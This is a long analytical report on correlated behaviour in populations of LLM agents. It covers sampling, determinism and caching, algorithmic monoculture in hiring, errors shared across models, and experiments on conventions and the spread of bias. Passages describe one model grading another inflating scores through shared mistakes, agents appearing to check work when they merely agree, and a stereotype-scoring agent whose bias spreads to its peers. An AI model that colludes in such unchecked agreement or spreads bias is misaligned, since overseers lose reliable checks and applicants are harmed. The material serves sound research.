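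With Gemma agents, evenly split groups always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70 percent of the group started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended near full agreement on that opinion and others near full agreement on the alternative. When 90 percent started with it, nearly all runs stayed with it. In another test, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50 and later left, and the group kept that opinion. Each Gemma agent sampled a new answer every time, but the rest of the group had already shifted the probabilities it sampled from.

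If sampling alone had produced the curves in the same experiments, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should have made them five times less steep, but the curves for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B barely changed. A likely explanation is that most of the variation between copies came from small differences in the text, since every query used new random names for the other agents and a newly shuffled list. If so, the copies had genuine variety from context, but the groups still tipped.

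In smaller populations, chance has more influence on which option the group settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents choose between two words, with points for matching and a penalty for not matching. All the agents ran on the same model, and each remembered its last five encounters. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs that ended with the favoured word rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 percent as the population grew.

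Chance made the outcomes of small groups harder to predict but no more moderate, since nearly every group still agreed on a single word. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For the larger populations, Flint and colleagues drew from stored probabilities instead of running the model each time, so those results depend on the same kind of independence as Baumann and Starnini's formula.

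### Refusals that do not last

A person with a high threshold can hold out indefinitely, but an agent that refuses because of a random draw may accept the next time it is asked. Banerjee and Moghaddas's undecided agents likewise had a new chance to accept at every step. If the draws are independent and an agent has a 5 percent chance of accepting each request, the chance that it accepts at least once in 20 requests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent.

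Two populations of 1,000 agents can look the same when each agent is asked once, with about 50 accepting, but respond very differently to repeated requests. In the first, 50 agents have low thresholds and the other 950 will not accept at this level of pressure, so only 50 have accepted after 20 identical requests. In the second, every agent has a 5 percent chance of accepting each request, so about 640 have accepted after 20 requests, and fewer than 50 are still refusing after 60.

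Baumann and Starnini limited this effect by asking again only when another neighbour had shared, so an agent with ten neighbours had at most ten chances. Working software may have no such limit. A program that retries a failed step or checks for messages every minute could send an agent the same request hundreds of times. Very low probabilities then matter, and they are hard to measure. If an agent refuses 200 times out of 200, its true chance of accepting could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. Even at 1 percent, it would more likely than not accept at least once in 100 requests.

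Memory could make refusals last longer if an agent that sees its earlier "no" tends to repeat it. But seeing a long history of requests could also make the agent more likely to agree. A developer who needs a refusal to last could store the decision outside the model and require new evidence before anyone asks the agent again.

### When copies stop drawing separately

The protection from sampling disappears if copies no longer make independent draws. Even a temperature of zero, however, does not always produce identical text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The main cause was variation in the number of other requests the server was handling, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it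 rounds them.

The texts were identical for their first 102 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). At the next token, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. If the request had been for a one-word decision, all 1,000 copies would very probably have given the same answer.

Copies of a model have more chances to diverge when their outputs are longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences can lead reasoning models into different chains of thought, sometimes changing whether they answer correctly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that such differences also accumulate over the turns of a conversation. An agent that reasons at length may therefore decide differently from its copies even at a temperature of zero.

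Small differences in the request can add more variety than the hardware does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical requests were repeated at a temperature of zero, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Slight changes to the input raised these shares to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every output was distinct.

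However, these studies mostly compare wording, and two differently worded answers can contain the same decision. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set, wrote software tests for the same 43 requirements in three runs. Its success rate was close to 96 percent each time, and for 33 of the requirements it produced the same number of valid tests in every run, though the tests could differ. Similarly, a thousand agents might all make the same payment even if each explains it differently.

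Some software can also deliberately repeat the same random draws by starting its random number generator from a chosen number, called a seed (unrelated to the seed of a cascade). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode in which the same request and seed always give the same output, even at a temperature above zero. In one test of 50 repeated trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs and the new mode gave one. The new mode was about 34 percent slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducible research.

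According to SGLang's documentation, the default seed for this kind of sampling is 42, so the same request for a joke at a temperature of 0.8 always produces the same joke. In *predictable outputs*, a guide to Cohere's commercial service, two requests for a random word both return "onomatopoeia" because they use the same seed. A developer who copied one configuration to many agents could therefore accidentally remove their independence, at least when they read the same text.

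Caching has the same effect. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests saving and reusing a model's responses to make repeated runs of a program identical. If many agents share a cache, all those that send the same request get the same saved answer.

The table shows what happens when each of 1,000 agents has a 30 percent chance of acting and there is no peer influence. In the middle row, the agents form ten equal groups, and the members of each group share one draw.

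| Independent draws among 1,000 agents | Episodes in which nobody acts | Episodes in which more than half act |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | practically none | practically none |
| 10 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |

When all agents share a single random draw, the outcome is always all or nothing, even though no agent has influenced another. The shared draw gives every agent the same hidden threshold in one episode and perhaps a different one in the next, so the variation from sampling increases the correlation ρ instead of σ.

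A shared document has a weaker effect, because agents can read the same text and still sample their decisions separately. Suppose 1,000 trading agents retrieve the same news report, which is alarming in half of all episodes, and an alarming report raises each agent's chance of selling from 5 to 55 percent. Each agent sells 30 percent of the time overall, but the number selling is around 50 or around 550, and very rarely near 300. Doubling the temperature would change the two probabilities to about 19 and 53 percent. That narrows the gap, but mostly because many more agents would sell when the report was not alarming.

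## What do studies of algorithmic monoculture show about similarity between models?

Random sampling and different documents make copies of one model differ. An organisation could also add variety by running its agents on models from several developers, but only if those models respond differently from one another. Research on algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or very similar algorithms by many decision makers, has tested how similar such models are. Much of this research concerns employers who screen job applicants, and one of its central results doesn't involve language models.

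### How a better shared algorithm can make hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock. The usual argument against monoculture involves a shock, since it compares monoculture to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own private evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

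Suppose there are three candidates. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, and the other two would be worth nothing. A private evaluator ranks Ana first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent. Both methods order the other two candidates at random.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so Ana misses out 15 percent of the time. If both use private evaluators, the firm that hires first overlooks her 40 percent of the time. The other firm then chooses between Ana and one remaining candidate. It makes the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, when its evaluator ranks Ana last or ranks her second, behind the candidate who is still available. Both firms therefore overlook her only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent of the time.

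| Ranking methods | Each firm's chance of hiring Ana | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both private | 44% | 8.8 |
| One private, one algorithm | 40.5% with private, 50.5% with algorithm | 9.1 |
| Both algorithm | 42.5% | 8.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but the firms lose the chance that one will catch the other's.

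Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can both rationally replace their private evaluators with the same, more accurate algorithm and yet lower the total value of the people they hire. Such an algorithm exists however accurate the evaluators are, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still worth more on average than the second name on the same list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

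Some common models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, but others do not. Under the Plackett–Luce model, for example, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain type of error, a firm can even do better using its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate independent one.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked cases are also small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss was about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain fell from 0.552 to 0.551. A much better algorithm would remove the loss. In the example with Ana, the shared algorithm would raise the total if it ranked her last less than 12 percent of the time.

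In this model, hiring a candidate removes them from the pool but doesn't change anyone's opinion of the others, so there is no cascade. The result shows that decision makers can be worse off when their errors coincide, even if they never imitate one another.

### Measuring how often everyone fails the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the harm to applicants instead. They used the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision maker. Their measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

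H = (share of people whom every decision maker fails) / (product of the decision makers' failure rates).

Suppose three employers each reject 20 percent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.8 percent of applicants would be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the actual share is 5 percent, H is 0.05/0.008 = 6.25. An H of 1 means that joint rejections are as common as independence predicts. The highest possible value here is 25, which occurs when all three employers reject the same people.

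A high value of H does not prove that the employers share an algorithm. Suppose 4.6 percent of applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires, so every employer has to reject them. If each employer independently rejects about 16 percent of the remaining applicants, its total rejection rate is again 20 percent and H is again 6.25. A measure of excess agreement therefore depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect without monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst makes different choices of this kind.

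Bommasani and Creel's group avoided some of this problem by controlling what the systems shared. In one set of experiments, they trained simple classifiers to predict things like credit risk, employment and health insurance. Some classifiers learned from the same people's records, while others learned from separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally increased H, but average error rates were nearly identical, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

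Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. The researchers built pairs of classifiers that decided whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some pairs used CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others were trained from scratch. The pairs trained from scratch had the highest H, although the researchers had expected the pairs built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often. The classifiers trained from scratch may have learned the quirks of the small celebrity dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

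For both images and text, H was also higher when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it than when they retrained the whole model. The unchanged model is the more relevant comparison for agents that differ only in their prompts, since a prompt doesn't change any of the model's parameters. But the experiments used small classifiers and predate current agents, so they are only a rough guide.

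### Models from different developers make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of language models. The researchers used answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

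| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on HuggingFace. On Helm, accuracy had a much larger effect than company. According to the fitted equation, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points. Buying a second model from another company may therefore add little variety if both models are among the most accurate.

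*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models using a different measure. Kim and colleagues say this measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model assigns to each answer, not just its final choice.

The link between accuracy and similarity also has a less worrying explanation. The best models fail mainly on the hardest questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. Two models will also appear to make the same mistake if they both choose the correct option and the answer key is wrong. Random guessing is a low baseline, because people who get a question wrong do not choose randomly among the remaining options either.

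Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. Kim's group used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grading model, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family as the grading model. This finding supports Gradient Institute's warning that a system can appear to have checked its work when its agents have merely agreed.

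Shared errors also limit the value of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on about 14 percent of questions.

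Forecasting errors give a closer measure of the correlation ρ, if each question counts as an episode. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Among human forecasters, they typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. If errors followed the earlier threshold model with a ρ of 0.77 and each agent erred 10 percent of the time, more than half of a large population would err together in about 7 percent of episodes.

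That calculation probably overstates the danger from shared flaws. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has given it a low probability, so they all err in the same direction. The comparison with people also comes from other research, whose questions may have been more or less predictable. The three models may well be more alike than human forecasters, but it is uncertain by how much.

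### Between one answer and many

Critics of algorithmic decisions have two nearly opposite fears. Under monoculture, every model gives a person the same answer, so someone with one rejection has nowhere else to turn. Under model multiplicity, many models are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, so a person's fate depends on which model an organisation happened to choose. Gorecki and Hardt made this contrast the title of a 2025 paper, *Monoculture or Multiplicity: Which is It?*

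The Colombian results contain some of both. Models that failed usually failed in the same way, but all 15 failed together on only 1.6 percent of questions. Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring was less reassuring. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen independently. Part of that gap must come from real differences in how well applicants fit the job, since all the firms used the same job description.

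Open-ended writing raises a similar measurement problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. It concluded from this and other tests that different models converge on similar ideas and that developers need to change how they train them.

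Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river and 13.6 percent compared it to a weaver. Comparisons to a sculptor and a pickpocket were both more common than those to a weaver, and many others, such as a glacier or a candle, were rarer. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

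Schaeffer's group also questioned the standard for calling two answers similar. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer's group instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs still passed the original test for similarity. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction. Neither team collected answers from people for comparison.

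The criticism weakens the claim of two clusters more than the claim of concentration, since 80 percent for one metaphor is still a lot. But the rare answers matter for cascades, because an average measure of similarity can easily miss the few agents whose low thresholds would start one. Most of the rare metaphors came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from, so a population without those models might produce far fewer rare metaphors.

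Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A developer can therefore get more variety without retraining a model, although making the metaphors more varied would not necessarily do the same for thresholds.

### Similarity that depends on the reward

These studies all measure how similar models are when they have no incentive to be similar or different. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models become more or less similar when they have such an incentive. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the rest earned one for giving a different answer from their partner.

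The researchers measured the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly chosen answers to the same request match. They gave each model each request 50 times under each condition.

| Task | People | Copies of the same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Both people and models adjusted their answers to the reward. For example, the models gave the number 1 in 5.8 percent of answers when any positive number would do, but in 78.8 percent when they had to match. Ballestero and colleagues call similarity without a reward "primary monoculture" and the adjustment to a reward "strategic monoculture".

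The column for different models is the fairer comparison with people, since no two human participants were copies of each other. Even different models agreed more than twice as often as people when there was no reward. Using different models instead of copies of one model did reduce agreement in every task. Pairs that agreed more without a reward also tended to agree more when rewarded for differing.

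The models had trouble giving different answers even though they could list many valid ones. When the researchers told a model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, its copies agreed only 12 percent of the time. Models that reason before answering were also better at differing than those that don't. Agreement between copies of DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 65 percent to 11 percent. Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly adjusted, and its copies still agreed 93 percent of the time when they were supposed to differ.

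Higher temperatures tended to reduce agreement, but even at the highest settings the models were still worse than people at differing. Giving the models personas based on the human participants did not eliminate this difference either. When different models played each other, personas did not make them better at differing and made them worse at matching.

No participant saw a partner's answer, so the agents reached high agreement without a cascade, partly because they tried to predict one another. Neither blocking messages between agents nor banning copying would prevent this kind of coordination. The experiment used models available in November 2025 and requests with no practical consequences, so it is better evidence of how similarity can arise than of how strong it would be among current agents at work.

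### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the harms of monoculture are smaller than critics suppose. They mainly dispute the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. Raghavan also co-developed the 2021 hiring model.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Exactly one candidate ends up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, so monoculture can change who is left out but not how many people are. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out in either case. Even when the firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by the first can still be hired by the second, because the first firm's choice has left the pool and the runner-up is now at the top.

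The argument is sound when the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one. It does not apply to Kim and colleagues' interviews, because one applicant can be interviewed by all 20 firms while another gets none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. They accept that film awards are different, since every jury can honour the same actor.

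Many decisions by AI agents have no fixed number of approvals, unlike hiring for a set number of jobs. If five agents wrongly block a customer's payment, no other customer gains a place. If all five wrongly approve a fraudulent payment, no limit on approvals stops them. Correlated decisions can then change the size of the harm as well as who suffers it, so the reply that one person's exclusion makes room for another does little to answer the concern.

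Hedden and Raghavan also show that sharing one algorithm can make the exclusion of a whole social group more or less likely, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a single shared one is certain to exclude a group, while several different ones might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, only the use of several can exclude a whole group, because their separate rejections may happen to cover all its members. This is a good reason not to treat diversity among algorithms as a cure for discrimination.

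Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection about information, which is that independent evaluators can correct one another, as the two private evaluators did in the example with Ana. They answer that a single algorithm could average all the evaluators' scores, a method known as an ensemble. Every firm would then share one ranking, but it would include every evaluator's information.

They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates. In both of their hiring arrangements, the shared ensemble hired the best people, separate evaluators came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. The separate evaluators' errors were independent, though, and an average helps much less when they are not. For k evaluators whose errors have standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the error of the average has standard deviation

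s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With s at 0.5, as in the simulations, the error for ten independent evaluators is 0.16. If ρ is 0.77, as in the comparison of forecasting models, the error is 0.45, so ten models are hardly better than one. Even an unlimited number could not reduce it below 0.44. The Colombian result, in which a majority vote did worse than the best model, is consistent with this. Hedden and Raghavan point out that correlation also weakens the case for separate evaluators, so this is mainly a reason to doubt that combining today's models recovers much information.

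Hedden and Raghavan also reply that competition gives firms an incentive to leave the monoculture, because a firm that finds information its rivals lack can hire good people whom they overlook. They cite a proof that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, they achieve at least half the best possible total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies the same kind of loss, also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it covers.

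A factor-of-two bound still allows the firms to lose half of the possible value, although typical losses may be much smaller. The ratio also makes sense only if the totals can't be negative. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already described cases in which a bad hire costs a firm more than the hire brings in, and monoculture turns a positive total into a negative one. So the bound is little help with rare, severe failures, which are the main concern with AI agents.

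### What a shared record does

Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to algorithmic monoculture. If a hiring platform's first few recommendations of a good candidate go badly, the platform may stop recommending that person, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its error. Employers who all rely on the same record will then all pass over the same good candidate.

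Suppose an unlucky start leads people to abandon the better of two options 10 percent of the time. If everyone shares one record, everyone abandons it in 10 percent of cases. If three groups keep fully separate records, at least one group abandons it in 27 percent of cases, but all three do in only 0.1 percent. The average share of people who choose badly is the same either way, but sharing the record makes the outcome more all-or-nothing.

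Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely to misidentify the better option than one split into separate groups. This result is closer to a cascade than their other hiring results, because early choices determine what later choosers know. They add that real platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough new information for everyone.

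In a hiring version of the simulation, firms cannot all choose the same candidate, so some have to try others. Firms with separate information still did better than firms that shared an ordinary estimate. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information led to much better hires than either, and identified the best candidates about as well as separate firms did. So the danger comes more from sharing a narrow body of evidence than from sharing itself.

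### Would random decisions help?

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on *Picking on the Same Person*, proposes that firms keep some randomness in their screening decisions. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she sees this as a cheap way to avoid shutting the same people out everywhere. Jain and colleagues also argue for some randomness when machine learning helps allocate scarce goods. They rely on John Broome's view that fairness can require giving people a chance in proportion to their claims.

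If the three employers in the earlier example share an algorithm and all reject the same 20 percent of applicants, H is 25. Suppose each employer instead gives everyone in that group an independent 10 percent chance of acceptance, and randomly rejects 2.5 percent of the other applicants to keep its overall rejection rate at 20 percent. The share rejected by all three then falls to about 0.2 × 0.9³ = 14.6 percent, and H falls to 18. Raising the chance of acceptance to 50 percent lowers H to about 3, but each employer then accepts half of the applicants that the algorithm rated worst.

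As with sampling, the draws must be independent. If the algorithm's supplier made a single draw for all three employers, the share rejected by all three would remain at 20 percent.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness demands such lotteries when some applicants are better qualified than others. They note that even if ideal fairness gave two people chances of 90 and 10 percent, accepting the first and rejecting the second with certainty would be closer to that ideal than giving them equal chances. Randomness is easier to justify when the algorithm can barely distinguish the applicants, because choosing at random then loses little accuracy.

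If agents watch one another, the randomness that breaks up joint rejections could also start a cascade, as chance early movers did in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations. Agents could avoid this by making their random decisions without seeing what the others did.

### Agreement is not a threshold

These studies give good reason to expect language models to share some errors and preferences, even when they come from different developers. They do not show that the models have similar thresholds, because almost all of the evidence comes from one-shot answers given without knowing what any other agent has chosen. This also limits how well the evidence can predict how AI traders would react to one another's sales.

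Suppose two agents each have ten peers, and one has a threshold of 2 and the other a threshold of 8. Both decline when no peers have acted, and both act when all ten have. A researcher who tested only those two situations would record perfect agreement. But the agents disagree whenever between two and seven peers have acted, and their behavior in that range can decide whether a cascade continues. Two models could also prefer different cities when asked alone, yet give up their choices under pressure from the same number of peers.

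To close this gap, researchers would have to measure each agent's response curve for the same decision, using both copies of one model with ordinary working prompts and agents built on different models. They would also need to repeat the test over many decisions, because they can estimate the threshold spread σ from a single decision but not the correlation ρ.

The measurement is feasible. Testing 20 agents on 50 decisions, with 11 possible numbers of acting peers, involves 11,000 combinations. Each combination needs only one run if the model's scores are available, as they were to Banerjee and Moghaddas. If researchers have to estimate each probability from 100 answers, they need 1.1 million queries, about half of what Baumann and Starnini used for a single political post. Researchers would mainly need to compare agents that share a model with otherwise similar agents that do not. If σ is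 smaller or ρ is larger among the agents that share a model, then sharing it makes thresholds more alike in the way that people who fear all-or-nothing cascades assume.

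## Do populations of one model cascade more than mixed populations?

Few experiments have compared groups of agents that all run one model with groups that run several. In one, reported in *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), preferences died out among three copies of a DeepSeek model but grew in a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. This difference comes from how Liu connected the agents, not from which models they ran, so it doesn't contradict the concern that sharing a model makes cascades more likely.

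### An apparent counterexample

Each of Liu's agents could answer a task with one of five strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence, and a weight for each strategy set how often the agent used it. In each round, an agent wrote two answers and another agent, the evaluator, picked the better one. The winning strategy's weight rose by 8 percent and the losing strategy's fell by 4 percent. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values and treated this distance as the evaluator's influence.

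The preferences that "died out" did so in a chain, where one agent evaluates the next, which then evaluates another. Liu multiplied the three influences along the chain and got an average of 0.0126 over four runs. The product had to be tiny because each influence was well below 1. Liu also measured influence separately for each pair of agents. Multiplying those values in the same way gives about 0.005 for the identical agents and 0.003 for the mixed group, so preferences should fade along a chain in both groups.

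The claim that preferences "grew" is based on a different calculation, for groups in which every agent evaluates every other. Liu put the influences in a table with one row and one column per agent and calculated its spectral radius, the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of preferences is multiplied at each step. If three agents each have an influence of g on the others, the spectral radius is 1 + 2g, because each agent keeps its own preference and gains g from each of the other two. Liu counts any value clearly above 1 as a cascade.

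| Group of three agents | Average influence | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek only, different instructions | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, different instructions | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, same neutral instructions | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The identical agents therefore have the higher value when the connections are the same. But the figures for different instructions are averages of four runs or come from one typical run, and the figure for neutral instructions comes from a single run, so the gaps between them are weak evidence.

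The growth condition is also almost impossible to fail. Every agent counts as influencing itself with a strength of 1, so any influence between agents pushes the spectral radius above 1. Liu acknowledges this and suggests subtracting the self-influence in future work. Subtracting it leaves 0.39 for the identical agents and 0.30 for the mix. Both are below 1, which in an epidemic model would mean that the infection dies out.

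The measure of influence also records only how far the weights moved, not whether they moved towards the evaluator's preference. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average influence was 0.13 in one test and 0.17 in another, about as high as in the mixed group. Liu gives a spectral radius of about 1.19 for coin flips and argues that the real groups' higher values show genuine contagion. But an average influence of 0.17 would normally imply a spectral radius of about 1.34, so 1.19 is possible only if the influences were very uneven.

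Liu also ran one live test in which three identical agents all evaluated one another. The evenness of their strategy weights fell by 0.9 to 1.6 percent, which Liu took as confirmation of a cascade. But the weights had started perfectly even, so any change would have made them less even.

Even a cleaner version of this experiment would not test a threshold. In Liu's equations, doubling the initial preference doubles everything that follows, so its strength doesn't affect whether it grows or fades. In a threshold model, the size of the push can decide whether a cascade happens, as with the hundred agents that ignored 24 others and all followed 25. Liu's result therefore has no bearing on the finding that a wider spread of thresholds can help a cascade start. That finding depends on some agents having low thresholds, and Liu did not look for such agents.

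### Small teams that mix models

A larger comparison found little difference between single-model and mixed teams. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied teams of three or four agents that reviewed computer code, job applicants or scientific papers. Each agent had its own role, such as checking code for security or for readability, and gave a score with reasons. The agents then read a summary of the discussion, a revised version of the work or one another's comments, and scored again. The researchers used nine models with public parameters and tested 16 mixed teams.

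Ganesh and colleagues tracked whether the scores moved closer together, whether the average drifted towards an end of the scale, and whether the average changed less from one round to the next. All three happened in every application. Neither mixing models nor repeating the process with new random draws noticeably reduced the resulting harms. They attribute the failure of mixing to blind spots that models from different families often share. This explanation agrees with the earlier evidence of correlated errors across providers.

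In the hiring task, the researchers also instructed one agent to score applicants by stereotype. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after that agent was removed. This persistence resembles the hysteresis in Bouchaud's model.

These measures are only loosely related to cascades. If scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 3, 4 and 4, they have converged without any agent tipping. Agents would also converge if one pointed out a real mistake and the others accepted the correction. Since all members of a team often read the same summary, some of the convergence may be a common shift caused by that text. The experiment is good evidence that mixing models doesn't automatically preserve disagreement in a small team, but much weaker evidence about whether a thousand agents would all make the same payment.

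Other comparisons do find an effect on speed. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups with several models took longer to agree than groups with one. In another arrangement, a central agent received judgements from two branches and agreed more often with the branch running its own model than with the branch running a different one. So a dissenting model may be less able to prevent an error if the agent making the final decision runs the same model as the majority.

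Mixed populations can still reach complete agreement, even when they take longer. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) put 24 agents in each population, with equal numbers running a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model was assigned a different label, and its agents started with memories full of that label. In the example run shown for each family, every agent eventually adopted the large model's label. Populations of a single model also reach agreement in this game, but the label they settle on depends on chance.

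### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The larger experiments use one model per population, so they can't test mixing directly, but they do show how much the outcome depends on which model a population runs. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the same matching game as Flint and colleagues' study of group size, in which random pairs of agents choose names. After a population had settled on one name, the researchers added agents that always used another. The smallest share of these committed agents that overturned the convention is much like a tipping seed, except that committed agents never switch names.

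The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 70B (one agent out of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2 70B (16 out of 24). Experiments with people have found a tipping point of about 25 percent. With Llama 3.1 70B, one convention was so unstable that the population abandoned it without any committed agents.

The range somewhat exaggerates the difference between models. The Llama 3 populations were twice as large as the others, their agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and they had a different time limit. The two extremes also depend on which name the population was trying to keep. Every model came to favour one of the two names, even when individual agents chose between them evenly at the start.

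Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this preference to how agents responded to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent. This difference was enough to make nearly every population favour M, though a test of single agents with no history would have missed it. Copies of one model can therefore share a bias that appears only after they begin to interact.

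### Where the committed agents sit

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, extended this game to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They used stored response probabilities from four models, and again gave every agent in a population the same model. The table shows the typical share of committed agents, placed at random among 10,000, that overturned a convention in at least half the runs. The "favoured" convention is the one the population tends to choose when any agent can meet any other.

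| Model | Favoured, everyone can meet | Favoured, four neighbours each | Other, everyone can meet | Other, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

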